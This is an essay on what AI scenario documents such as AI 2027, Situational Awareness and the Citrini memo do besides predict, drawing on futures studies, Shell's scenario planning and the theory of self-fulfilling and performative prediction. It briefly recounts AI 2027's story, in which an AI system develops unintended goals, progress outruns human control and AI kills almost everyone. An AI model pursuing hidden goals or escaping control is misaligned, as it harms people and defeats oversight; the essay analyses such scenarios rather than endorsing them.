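# What AI scenario documents do besides predict

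## What is an AI scenario document, and what do its authors say it is for?

An AI scenario document tells a connected story, usually with dates, about how artificial intelligence may develop and what would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to work at OpenAI, posted an early one in August 2021. Since 2024, former AI company staff, investors, think tanks and the British government have written much longer ones. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The project reports in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the scenario's web page within a few weeks.

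People mostly argue about whether AI scenario documents will come true, but for several of them nobody will know the full answer until the 2030s. In the meantime, officials read them, investors trade after reading them, and other writers respond to them.

### Forecasts, scenarios, timelines and AGI

A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold, which its author may present as likely, merely possible or desirable. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, that someone can later score.

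Two bets that the AI Futures Project accepted after publishing its scenario, *AI 2027*, show that scoring a whole scenario takes much more judgement than scoring a single forecast. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach a milestone called the "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028, a forecast that one judge can settle. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* as a whole would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The parties plan to settle that bet in April 2028 with a panel drawn from three named people and the top three AI systems of the day.

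An AI timeline is a person's or a model's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human mental work, though definitions vary. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. Lifland set a higher bar in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, requiring AI to be better than the top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks. Lifland reserves "superintelligence" for a system whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human.

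The forecast date depends on the definition used. In that interview, Lifland gave even odds of fully automated coding by about 2032, AGI by about 2035 and superintelligence by about 2036. A reader who does not check which milestone each date refers to could mistake these for conflicting forecasts.

### Modal and median dates

It also matters whether a forecast date is a mode or a median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines the modal year as the single most likely year, and the median date as the point by which there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' modal year for AGI was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

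The most likely story can leave out disruptions even when some disruption is likely. The AI Futures Project gave an example when it answered a writer who had imagined a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest all slowing AI down. If each of these has a 30% chance, each is more likely not to happen, so the most likely story includes none of them. But at least one of them will probably happen.

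If the three shocks are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. The path with no shocks is still the most likely single path, because a path with one shock, such as a crash without war or unrest, has a chance of only 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%. An author who writes down the most likely path therefore leaves out all three shocks, and has about a one in three chance of being right to do so.

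Suppose, with invented delays, that AGI comes in 2027 if nothing goes wrong, and that a crash delays it by one year, unrest by two and a war by four. The probability for 2027 stays at 34%, the highest of any year. 2028 and 2029 get about 15% each, and the rest falls in later years, through 2034. The cumulative probability is 49% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% only in 2029, so the same person can consistently give 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median.

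This calculation assumes the shocks are independent, which is questionable because a war over Taiwan would probably cause a market crash. The more correlated the shocks are, the lower the chance that at least one happens. If they always happened together, that chance would drop to 30%, leaving a 70% chance of no shocks, and the median would return to 2027. But the project's list of shocks ended in "etc", and each additional independent shock would push the median later.

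Lifland described a related problem on AXRP. If some wild event has a 3% chance each month, an author who always writes down the likelier outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland thought the team had probably put in too few surprises. A New York Times column on the launch, which The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, raised the opposite concern, that a writer who wants a dramatic story may miss duller outcomes in which AI causes little trouble.

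AI 2027 also kept its date partly because changing it would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the writing began but moved later during it, and Lifland recalled that shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a large amount of work. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year, meaning the single most likely year, with a newer median, so part of the delay they reported came from the difference between the two measures.

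### The main documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays published that June. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The central argument extrapolates growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they grow by a factor of ten a year and 10,000 over four years. From this, and from gains in turning chatbots into agents, Aschenbrenner concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". In the scenario, automated researchers then compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and the US government takes charge of the AGI effort by 2027 or 2028.

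*AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a month-by-month narrative with a side panel of running numbers, backed by separate research papers. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and by the end of 2027 AI far exceeds people at every mental task. Evidence appears that the newest system has goals its makers did not intend, and a committee must choose between racing on and slowing down. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 if the committee races on, but humans stay in control if it slows down.

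*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) reads like ordinary investment research, except that it is dated 30 June 2028. Citrini Research published the memo on 22 February 2026. James Van Geelen, who runs the firm, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah, according to the eFinancialCareers article *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. In the 2028 they imagine, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak. As AI improves, firms cut staff, the dismissed workers spend less, and firms with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their margins, which repeats the cycle. Losses then spread to software loans, life insurers and mortgages. The memo tells this story through invented news headlines about real companies. At the end, Van Geelen and Shah return to February 2026 and point out that investors still have time to examine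 their portfolios.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, written by a team that overlaps heavily with the one behind *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies advance slowly together. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues write in their launch post, *AI 2040* (2026), that it would have come in 2030 without the agreement.

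*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", where progress slows, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For an earlier set, officials took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 set uses the same method but adds a sixth uncertainty, worker displacement. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five scenarios, each with two endings.

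Essays by company heads are borderline examples of the genre. The main one is "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay of about 14,000 words by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about what powerful AI could achieve if everything went right. Amodei presents it as a set of educated guesses and gives few dates. The New York Times column classed it and *Situational Awareness* as manifestos, but called *AI 2027* a "forecast scenario".

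### What the authors say they are offering

Aschenbrenner describes the status of the series in its last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*. The other authors do so near the beginning.

| Document | The authors' description | Likelihood they attach |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | "the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade" | Modal, within "a wide range of possibilities" |
| *AI 2027* | "Our goal is predictive accuracy"; "not a recommendation or exhortation" | 2027 as modal year, medians later |
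| Citrini memo | "a scenario, not a prediction" | None; parts of it certain not to happen |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | "tools for exploring uncertainty, stress-testing and developing policy" | None, by design |
| *AI 2040* | "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" | Not the authors' best guess |

These labels are honest, but none of them applies to every sentence in its document. The British officials call their scenarios "not predictions", but one of their key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Van Geelen and Shah don't commit to an unemployment figure, but they are "certain" that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate, and readers can hold them to that claim.

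Aschenbrenner's series has the opposite problem, because he labels as descriptive what often reads as advocacy. In *The Project*, the chapter on a government AGI effort, he claims that the state will step in whether anyone likes it or not, and he calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive". But a heading in the same chapter calls The Project "the only way", and several paragraphs argue that the country needs it. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the series in May 2026 and found most of the technology claims on track and most of the political ones unfulfilled, including a merger of the AI labs and trillions of dollars from Congress. Dubach classes the political claims as "prescriptions", although Aschenbrenner wrote that these things would happen. As forecasts they are so far doing badly, though some have until 2028, but if they were advice, the fact that they haven't happened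 is little evidence of whether the advice was good.

*AI 2040* separates recommendation from prediction most clearly. It recommends an agreement that it does not expect governments to adopt, and predicts what would follow if they did. The whole document is therefore a conditional forecast, which nobody can score unless the agreement is adopted. It explains that it takes this form because most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny".

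*AI 2027* states accuracy as its goal, but its introduction also expresses the hope of starting a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". Further down, it says that choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race, but declines to endorse the slowdown ending as a roadmap. Lifland gave more reasons for the scenario on the AXRP podcast. He said that nobody had gamed out an AI takeover in detail, and that a concrete story would give critics something to disagree with and help those who agreed to set priorities. He also said it would reach a wide audience, because a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The second ending was included partly to show what success would require, and partly so that readers would not think the authors surer of disaster than they were. None of these aims conflicts with accuracy, but they mean the authors would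 judge the scenario by other standards too.

### Purpose, use and effect

A document's purpose is what its author wanted it to do, and the best evidence for that is usually what the author says. Its use is what readers do with it. An effect is a change that would not have happened without the document, and effects are the hardest of the three to establish. A document's function is what it does in the world, whether or not its author intended it.

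A scenario's effects can differ from its stated purpose. Lifland and colleagues wanted other people to write rival scenarios and offered prizes for the best. The attention exceeded their expectations, but Lifland told AXRP that few of the resulting works were of high quality and that many readers had fixed on the year 2027 itself. Van Geelen and Shah said their "sole intent" was to model a neglected possibility. Days later Bloomberg, in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), suggested that the week's fall in share prices was perhaps the first to owe something to "a self-published work of fiction". In the British case, purpose and use agree. Officials wrote the scenarios for testing policies, and the Government Office for Science reports that departments have used the earlier set that way, though this does not show whether any policy changed as a result.

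Effects are also poor evidence of motive. A fall in share prices does not show that Van Geelen and Shah wanted one, and the existence of Aschenbrenner's investment firm does not show that he wrote the essays to raise money for it. Even a proven motive would not settle whether a forecast is right, since people can profit from true claims as well as false ones.

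## What do futures researchers say scenarios are for?

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling short stories about how hostile states might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, an acquaintance in the film business, suggested calling them "scenarios", as Art Kleiner recounts in his strategy+business article *The man who saw the future*. Most of the wars Kahn described could never happen together, so he can't have meant them all as predictions. Researchers in futures studies, the field that examines how people imagine and plan for the future, still disagree about whether a prediction can count as a scenario. They have also proposed several ways to judge a scenario besides whether it comes true.

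### Three questions a scenario can answer

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen. They include forecasts of the most likely course and what-if scenarios, which trace the likely results of a particular event. Explorative scenarios address what can happen to things outside the user's control, or as a result of a strategy the user might adopt. Normative scenarios address how to reach a target by adjusting or replacing present arrangements.

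By this scheme, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* are forecasts. The Citrini memo is a what-if scenario about the economic effects of rapid AI progress, and the British government's five futures are explorative. *AI 2040* is mostly normative. Börjeson and colleagues point out that a single study can mix types. For example, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is partly normative.

Readers should check each type differently. For a forecast, they should look at how the forecaster's earlier claims turned out. For a set of explorative scenarios, they should mainly look for important possibilities that the set leaves out. A normative scenario fails if any of its steps could not follow from the one before. Readers can also change a document's type by how they use it. An official who reads *AI 2027* only to learn what might go wrong is using a forecast as an explorative scenario, and should also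 read at least one very different scenario.

Some practitioners reject such a broad definition. Börjeson and colleagues concede that Kahn would not have counted predictive work as scenarios, but say they included it because many people now use the word that way. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), planners at the oil company wrote that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences". This definition excludes two of the three categories. The British set would still qualify, but *AI 2027* would be a prediction and *AI 2040* a preference.

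### Pierre Wack and the managers at Shell

Shell's narrow definition goes back to Pierre Wack, who ran its scenario work from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack frankly described how the early attempts failed.

The first set, from 1971, contained four futures, with figures for how much tax the oil-producing governments would take in each. The futures covered a wide range and each was consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them. Wack decided that the team had merely put numbers on uncertainties that everybody already knew about.

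For the second set of scenarios, in September 1972, the team studied what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so Iran would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia could pump more, but it would earn money it had no good way to spend. The team concluded that a serious disruption of supply was coming, probably around 1975.

Most Shell managers expected steady expansion, so the team also wrote a scenario in which it happened, and showed that it needed three miracles. Companies would have to find huge new reserves in every oil region at once. Producing countries would have to exhaust their oil to suit consumers. And there would have to be no war or accident that interrupted supply, because no spare capacity would be left. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at about 30% in each region. If four regions had independent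 chances of 30%, all four would succeed less than 1% of the time.

The directors were impressed, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that managers act on a mental model of the world, which he called a "microcosm", and that a report has no effect unless it changes that model. He then aimed to change managers' models rather than to produce a good document. In 1973 his team told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one.

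Wack counted the 1973 scenarios as a success, but the evidence he gave is weak. He wrote that the oil embargo, which began that October, convinced any managers who still had doubts. The embargo would have changed minds even at oil companies that had no scenarios.

### How far the Shell scenarios worked

According to Shell (2013), a history marking 40 years of its scenarios, the 1973 crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. But Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, writes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. Kleiner writes that the planners had warned of as much as $10, and that the price reached $13 by 1975. Even on Kleiner's figures, the planners were better at foreseeing a price shock than its size. Jefferson also found the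 growth and inflation estimates circulating at Shell when he arrived too optimistic.

Accounts also conflict on how the scenarios affected Shell's decisions. Kleiner credits the energy crisis scenarios with helping Shell prosper more than its rivals, partly because managers began ordinary cost-cutting before the embargo. He adds that Shell often seemed to ignore later warnings, and that Wack left thinking the method was not nearly effective enough at changing how managers saw the world. The historian Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operational strategy. Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) argues that the method gained legitimacy through the "thought leadership" industry, in which companies came to rely on the charisma of scenario experts. But Turnbull went through Wack's papers for *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*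 (2022) and found that Wack's forecasts did influence the company.

One of the clearest cases of scenarios influencing a decision was a costly mistake. Jefferson traces Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, to scenario work from 1971 that gave coal and nuclear power a much larger role. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981.

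A scenario's influence also seems to have depended on whether senior leaders took ownership of it. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that this is why Shell's later scenarios had far deeper impact than the early ones, even though the later ones were perhaps less farsighted. If that is right, a scenario's influence inside an organisation is a poor guide to its quality.

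### Prediction, decisions and learning

Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, describe three kinds of success, which can help in judging mixed records like Shell's. A scenario has predictive success if the future turns out as it described, decision success if people go on to make good decisions, and learning success if it engages people and helps them learn. Hulme and Dessai also distinguish the scenario as a product, which others can use, from the process of making it. People who take part in the process may benefit even if the product is poor.

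The United Kingdom published a series of national climate scenarios between 1991 and 2002. Hulme and Dessai (2008) point out in *Negotiating future climates for public policy* that such scenarios have practical uses in engineering design, spatial planning and policy, and can also teach and motivate people. The UK scenarios had a poor record as predictions. In *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?*, Dessai and Hulme (2008) compared four generations of them with the temperature record for central England, which warmed faster between 1961–1990 and 1978–2007 than in most of the projections, particularly in summer.

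That result doesn't show whether the scenarios achieved the other two kinds of success. An engineer who planned for the warming in the scenarios would have planned for too little, but would still have done better than one who assumed no warming. To establish decision success, a researcher would have to find out what the engineer would have done without the scenarios, and judge the decision by what the engineer could have known, because good decisions sometimes end badly. To establish learning success, the researcher would need evidence of what people believed before and after they saw the scenarios. Both are harder to measure than temperature, which is probably one reason why arguments about scenarios so often return to whether they were right.

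People who joined the tabletop exercises for *AI 2027* or commented on its drafts took part in the process, while visitors to the web page got only the product. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argues that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that some can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language for discussing them. Avin thinks workshops and role-plays, which involve people in the process, are perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic and draw on data. The chapter led to a role-playing exercise about AI called Intelligence Rising, so this is partly the view of someone who designs such exercises.

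### Hodges' six uses for a bad model

In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), the RAND researcher James Hodges addressed the same problem in computer models of war. He called a model "bad" if some data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in some respect, or if nobody has been able to check it. Most combat models were bad in at least one of these ways, but the armed forces used them anyway. A model must pass tests before its predictions can be trusted, so a bad model cannot be trusted to predict. Hodges listed six other uses that can still be logically sound, each with its own test.

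| Use | Hodges' example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | A program that displays where the Air Force's broken and working parts are | It reads in the right numbers and displays them correctly; if the aim is better data, the data improve |
| Part of an automatic system | A repair scheduler that relies on a false model of how parts fail | The whole system works when someone measures its results directly |
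| *A fortiori* ("all the more so") argument | Rejecting a weapon that does badly in a simulation gentler than real combat | The conclusion holds in the model, the model marks a limit on reality, and reality's departures from it strengthen the conclusion |
| Aid to thinking | A combat simulation that prompts an analyst to investigate something | The number of good ideas for the money and time spent |
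| Selling an idea | An architect's scale model | It represents the idea and displays the benefits |
| Training | A train simulator that shows stripes in the side windows, because simulated telegraph poles distract trainees | The trainee learns the intended behaviour |

Hodges was strictest about the fourth use. A surprising result from a bad model teaches an analyst something about the model's assumptions. It becomes a discovery about the world only if the analyst then finds evidence for it elsewhere. To show how little the model contributes, Hodges proposed that a research team draw up briefing charts with blanks for the numbers and pay his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in. The team would keep any chart it could find a plausible explanation for and throw away the rest. This would cost much less than a simulation, and the nephew's numbers would have the same logical standing.

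### Applying the six uses to *AI 2027*

Although *AI 2027* is a story with calculations behind it rather than a computer program, much of it fits Hodges' definition because it is too early to tell whether the events it describes will happen. It also claims predictive accuracy, the one purpose his list leaves out. Readers can test that claim as the dates pass, and can already check which of the other uses the document supports.

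*AI 2027* has some value as bookkeeping. Its supporting papers bring together evidence about AI progress, and anyone can check the figures for the period before its publication in April 2025. Figures for later dates, including the running numbers beside the story, depend on assumptions and so don't count as bookkeeping. When a colleague wanted to count a nuclear war model's results as bookkeeping, Hodges refused for the same reason, since turning inputs into results takes assumptions about how such a war would go. The second use, running an automatic system, does not apply to *AI 2027*.

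A scenario can support an *a fortiori* argument, but it is easy to get the argument backwards. Suppose an official shows that a government could set up an emergency reporting rule for AI companies in the few months that *AI 2027* allows. The government could then also do it if progress were slower, because it would have more time, so the argument fails only if progress is faster than in the story. But if the official argues that an expensive measure is justified in the story and therefore in reality, the conclusion does not follow, because slower progress would weaken the case for the measure. Many urgent appeals to *AI 2027* make this second kind of argument, so they need evidence that the timing is about right.

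*AI 2027* is best suited to the fourth use. Readers might never have asked what a government should do if a company found signs that its newest system had unintended goals. The story makes that question concrete, though it cannot answer it. If Lifland's low opinion of most of the rival scenarios is right, that part of the project had a poor yield by Hodges' measure. *AI 2027* could also be used for training, where a story may be unrealistic on purpose. The US Army's National Training Center pits visiting units against an unusually skilled opponent so that their mistakes have consequences. A trainer could likewise use the speed of *AI 2027* to put officials under pressure. The test would be whether those officials handled a crisis better afterwards.

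### Selling an idea

Hodges' example of selling an idea came from a RAND project for the US Navy. The team planned a spreadsheet that would let the Navy trade off spending on transport against spending on spare parts for aircraft. The armed forces found this idea strange, so the team first had to sell it, and even a crude spreadsheet would help with that. But the Navy could not use a crude spreadsheet to predict how much a particular trade-off would save. Using the model for prediction would need a separate justification.

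Hodges thought this use of a bad model "almost begs to be used disingenuously", so he said the seller must believe the benefits are real and attach suitable caveats. For an architect's model, he wrote, the caveat would be "do not attempt to live in it". He admitted this sounds silly but thought it was the right form for such a warning.

*AI 2027* clearly represents the idea that companies may automate their own AI research, that progress may then outrun human control, and that a race between countries makes this more likely. The benefit it shows is avoiding a disaster, which readers can see by comparing the two endings. The authors also appear to believe what they wrote, since they accepted bets on it and published dated forecasts that will embarrass them if AI stalls.

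The caveats are harder to assess, because *AI 2027* included some but many readers remembered only the year. Hodges required the seller to give the caveats, not to make sure the buyer absorbed them. He had in mind an analyst briefing a client, who could ask questions. *AI 2027* passes his test, but the test looks too weak for a document with a mass audience.

*Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues, 2019) argues that anyone who puts a model to a new purpose has to justify it again for that purpose. It warns of models that succeed partly at several purposes and adequately at none. Scenarios carry the same risk. If a forecast misses its date, its defenders may reply that the aim was to provoke thought. That is a fair reply for the British scenarios, which were never presented as predictions. *AI 2027* was presented as a prediction, so a missed date would count against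 it even if it had also provoked a great deal of thought.

### Promises, imaginaries and fictional expectations

Wack and Hodges both treat a scenario as a tool for some user. Sociologists of technology pay more attention to what people gain by describing the future in public.

The sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente helped to found in the 1990s, starts with a promise that a technology will soon be able to do something valuable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises a 2006 article by Mads Borup and colleagues, including van Lente, as saying that the promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it easier to fulfil. The promise is therefore performative, meaning that it changes the future it describes. Van Lente added that once other people accept a promise and plan around it, it becomes a requirement. Funders expect results by certain dates, competitors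 fear being left behind, and those who made the promise have to deliver or explain themselves.

Shell's record includes promises that completed only part of this cycle. The 1971 scenarios brought money into nuclear power, but the reactor never became profitable. After the embargo, governments announced programmes to develop alternatives to oil, but Jefferson recalls that by June 1975 Shell's planners were dismissing these as "empty words and paper tigers".

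Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. These are broader than expectations, which may concern a single product, because they include ideas about how people ought to live and who should lead them toward that life. Once an imaginary takes hold, people come to see it as the natural course of events and stop discussing the alternatives. Jasanoff and Kim first used the idea to compare countries and later extended it to companies.

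Jens Beckert's *Imagined Futures* (2016) deals with economic decisions. Investors, for example, cannot calculate the return on a really new technology because nobody knows the odds, so they need some account of how things will turn out and act as if it were true. Beckert calls such accounts "fictional expectations" because nobody can check them when investors decide, though some turn out to be correct.

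Barkett applies these ideas to two essays from 2024, Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and "The Intelligence Age" by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Both writers reject the role of prophet but make predictions anyway, and both present AGI as the next step in human history. Both admit risks while telling an optimistic story, and both imply that companies like theirs are indispensable while saying little about those companies being businesses. Because the two companies compete and had reasons to sound different, Barkett infers that the similarities come at least partly from their shared position. Two essays are a small sample, and the analysis doesn't cover authors outside the companies. The concept of an imaginary also fits *AI 2027* badly, because that scenario is famous for a future its authors want to prevent.

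### Where the two accounts conflict

In Wack's view, scenarios free managers from a single picture of the future. Barkett describes imaginaries as doing almost the opposite, because a vision that takes hold makes other futures hard to think about. Practitioners can partly answer that Shell offered several futures while an imaginary offers one, but whoever writes the set also decides what to leave out. In *Ghost in a Shell*, the historian Jenny Andersson treats Shell's scenarios as both management techniques and large narratives about the world. According to Turnbull, she argues that they contrasted a harmonious world of markets with a chaotic one under state control.

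Turnbull's own research shows that Shell's scenario work also served the company's interests. In 1973 its planners urged governments to save energy, which is odd advice from an oil company. Turnbull argues that Shell feared nationalisation, which would be less likely if consumers depended less on oil. He also finds that current and former oil company staff helped bring scenarios, and Shell's ideas about energy conservation, into the British government. So the same work could broaden the thinking of Shell's managers and narrow the options that British officials considered. Shell had an interest in giving the warning, but the embargo bore it out.

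The sociological theories describe how promises could have effects, but they are not evidence that a particular text had them. Barkett admits that a close reading can identify how an essay works as rhetoric but not whether it persuaded anyone. To show that a scenario attracted money or changed a policy, a researcher needs a dated decision, evidence that the decision-makers knew the scenario, and some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently. Turnbull comes much closer to this with company papers and government archives than Barkett can with two essays. Even so, he notes that other oil companies were also warning governments about shortages. British officials might have heard much the same message if Shell had never written a scenario.

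## Can publishing a scenario change whether it comes true?

The idea that a statement about the future can help make itself come true is older than the sociology of expectations. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) told a parable about a bank. A rumour that the sound bank is failing makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. His main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions as supposed strikebreakers, and some of those workers, who had few other jobs open to them, then took strikers' jobs.

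A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, starts out false, so a rumour that a bank is insolvent would not count if the bank already was. Merton also saw that believers rarely discover their mistake, because they can point to the outcome as proof that they were right. *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2019) recounts that he called this a "reign of error".

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam can send enough drivers onto other roads that the jam never forms. People who publish warnings hope for this effect, and the race ending of *AI 2027* is one such warning.

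### Can a public forecast be correct?

Publishing a forecast of human affairs can change what happens, because people may react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast can still exist, and Herbert Simon published a similar proof the same year.

Let p be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and let r(p) be the true probability once people have read p and reacted to it. Suppose that r is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the true probability. Since a probability cannot be below 0 or above 1, r(p) is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1. There must therefore be a value p*, called a fixed point, at which r(p*) = p*. A forecaster who publishes p* is correct even after everyone has reacted. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts made up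 of several numbers.

The table shows two invented cases. Belief in the event makes it more likely in one, as with the bank run, and less likely in the other, as with the traffic jam.

| Published probability p | Self-fulfilling: r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | Self-defeating: r(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 26% |

In both cases the fixed point is 50%, meaning that a published forecast of 50% would be accurate. A published forecast of 90% is too high by 16 percentage points in the self-fulfilling case and by 64 in the self-defeating one.

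The proof shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, a forecaster has to know how the chance of an AI disaster varies with the published chance of one, and nobody knows that. The proof also depends on continuity. Suppose a government acts only when the published probability of a disaster reaches 50%, and that acting cuts the true probability from 80% to 20%. No forecast is then correct, because the true probability is 80% after any forecast below 50% and 20% after any other. The task is easier for a forecaster who doesn't know the government's exact threshold, because each extra point of published probability then only makes action somewhat more likely. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if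 the economy is otherwise well behaved.

A worried forecaster may also not want to publish the correct forecast. If the event in the self-defeating case is a catastrophe, publishing the correct forecast of 50% leaves a 50% chance of it, while publishing an exaggerated 90% cuts the chance to 26%. But this works only if readers keep believing the forecaster, and they would probably stop if they learned of the exaggeration. A conditional forecast avoids the problem, because "If everyone ignores this danger, its chance is 80%" is true in the self-defeating case however readers respond. The two endings of *AI 2027* are roughly conditional forecasts, since each depends on what a committee decides.

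### What the outcome cannot show

Suppose that before anyone published a forecast, people put the chance of some event at 10%. In the self-fulfilling case, its true chance was 26%, and a published forecast of 90% raises it to 74%. If the event happens, the forecaster looks prescient, although it probably would not have happened without the forecast. In the self-defeating case, the same forecast cuts the chance from 74% to 26%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster looks foolish, although the forecast probably prevented it.

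Comparing more published forecasts with their outcomes would not show whether publishing changed those outcomes. If a thousand events each had a 74% chance anyway, and published forecasts raised the chance of another thousand from 26% to 74%, about 740 would happen in each group. To tell the groups apart, a researcher would need to know how often such events happen when nobody publishes a forecast, for instance by keeping some forecasts sealed. For a single event, the researcher would have to trace particular decisions, as Turnbull did with Shell's scenarios.

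The possibility that a scenario changes what happens makes *AI 2027* harder to score. If AI progress turns out safer than in its race ending, admirers can say the warning worked, and critics can say the danger was never real. The outcome would fit both explanations, and without evidence that the scenario changed a decision, any warning that didn't come true could be counted as a success.

### Performative prediction

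Machine-learning researchers have studied the same feedback in predictive models. If a lender's software predicts that an applicant will default, the lender may charge that applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proposed a general framework for such cases, in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would not change it.

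Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. The usual guarantee requires that people not react too strongly to a change in the predictions. Formally, ε must be less than γ/β, where ε is how far the data shift for a given change in the model, β is how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the error measure, and γ is how sharply that measure curves around its lowest point. Each round of retraining then divides the distance to the stable point by at least γ/(εβ).

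Both invented cases meet this condition. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, and in both cases it is 0.6. In the self-fulfilling case, a forecaster who publishes 90% and then keeps republishing the true probability will publish 74%, 64%, 59% and so on, approaching 50%. In the self-defeating case, the forecasts swing from 90% to 26%, 64%, 41% and 55%, but they also settle at 50%. If people reacted more strongly, the swings could grow instead. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to algorithms that update continually. Any such algorithm reaches stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight over time.

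A stable forecast can still perform badly, however. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the stable point with the worst possible error. The same is true of the self-fulfilling case, where an honest forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 100% instead makes the event 80% likely and has an expected error of only 0.20, because the exaggeration has made the outcome easier to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, where a predictor fits the world as it is, from steering, where it moves the world towards its predictions, and a good score can come from either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returns to the question of 1954. It shows how to find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass every efficient test of accuracy,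 and raises the question of whether they are valuable.

These results are mainly useful as a way of thinking about scenarios. A company can retrain its model on thousands of new outcomes, but someone who writes an AI scenario will see only one history. The AI Futures Project revises its dates, but it cannot measure how much its previous dates changed what AI companies did.

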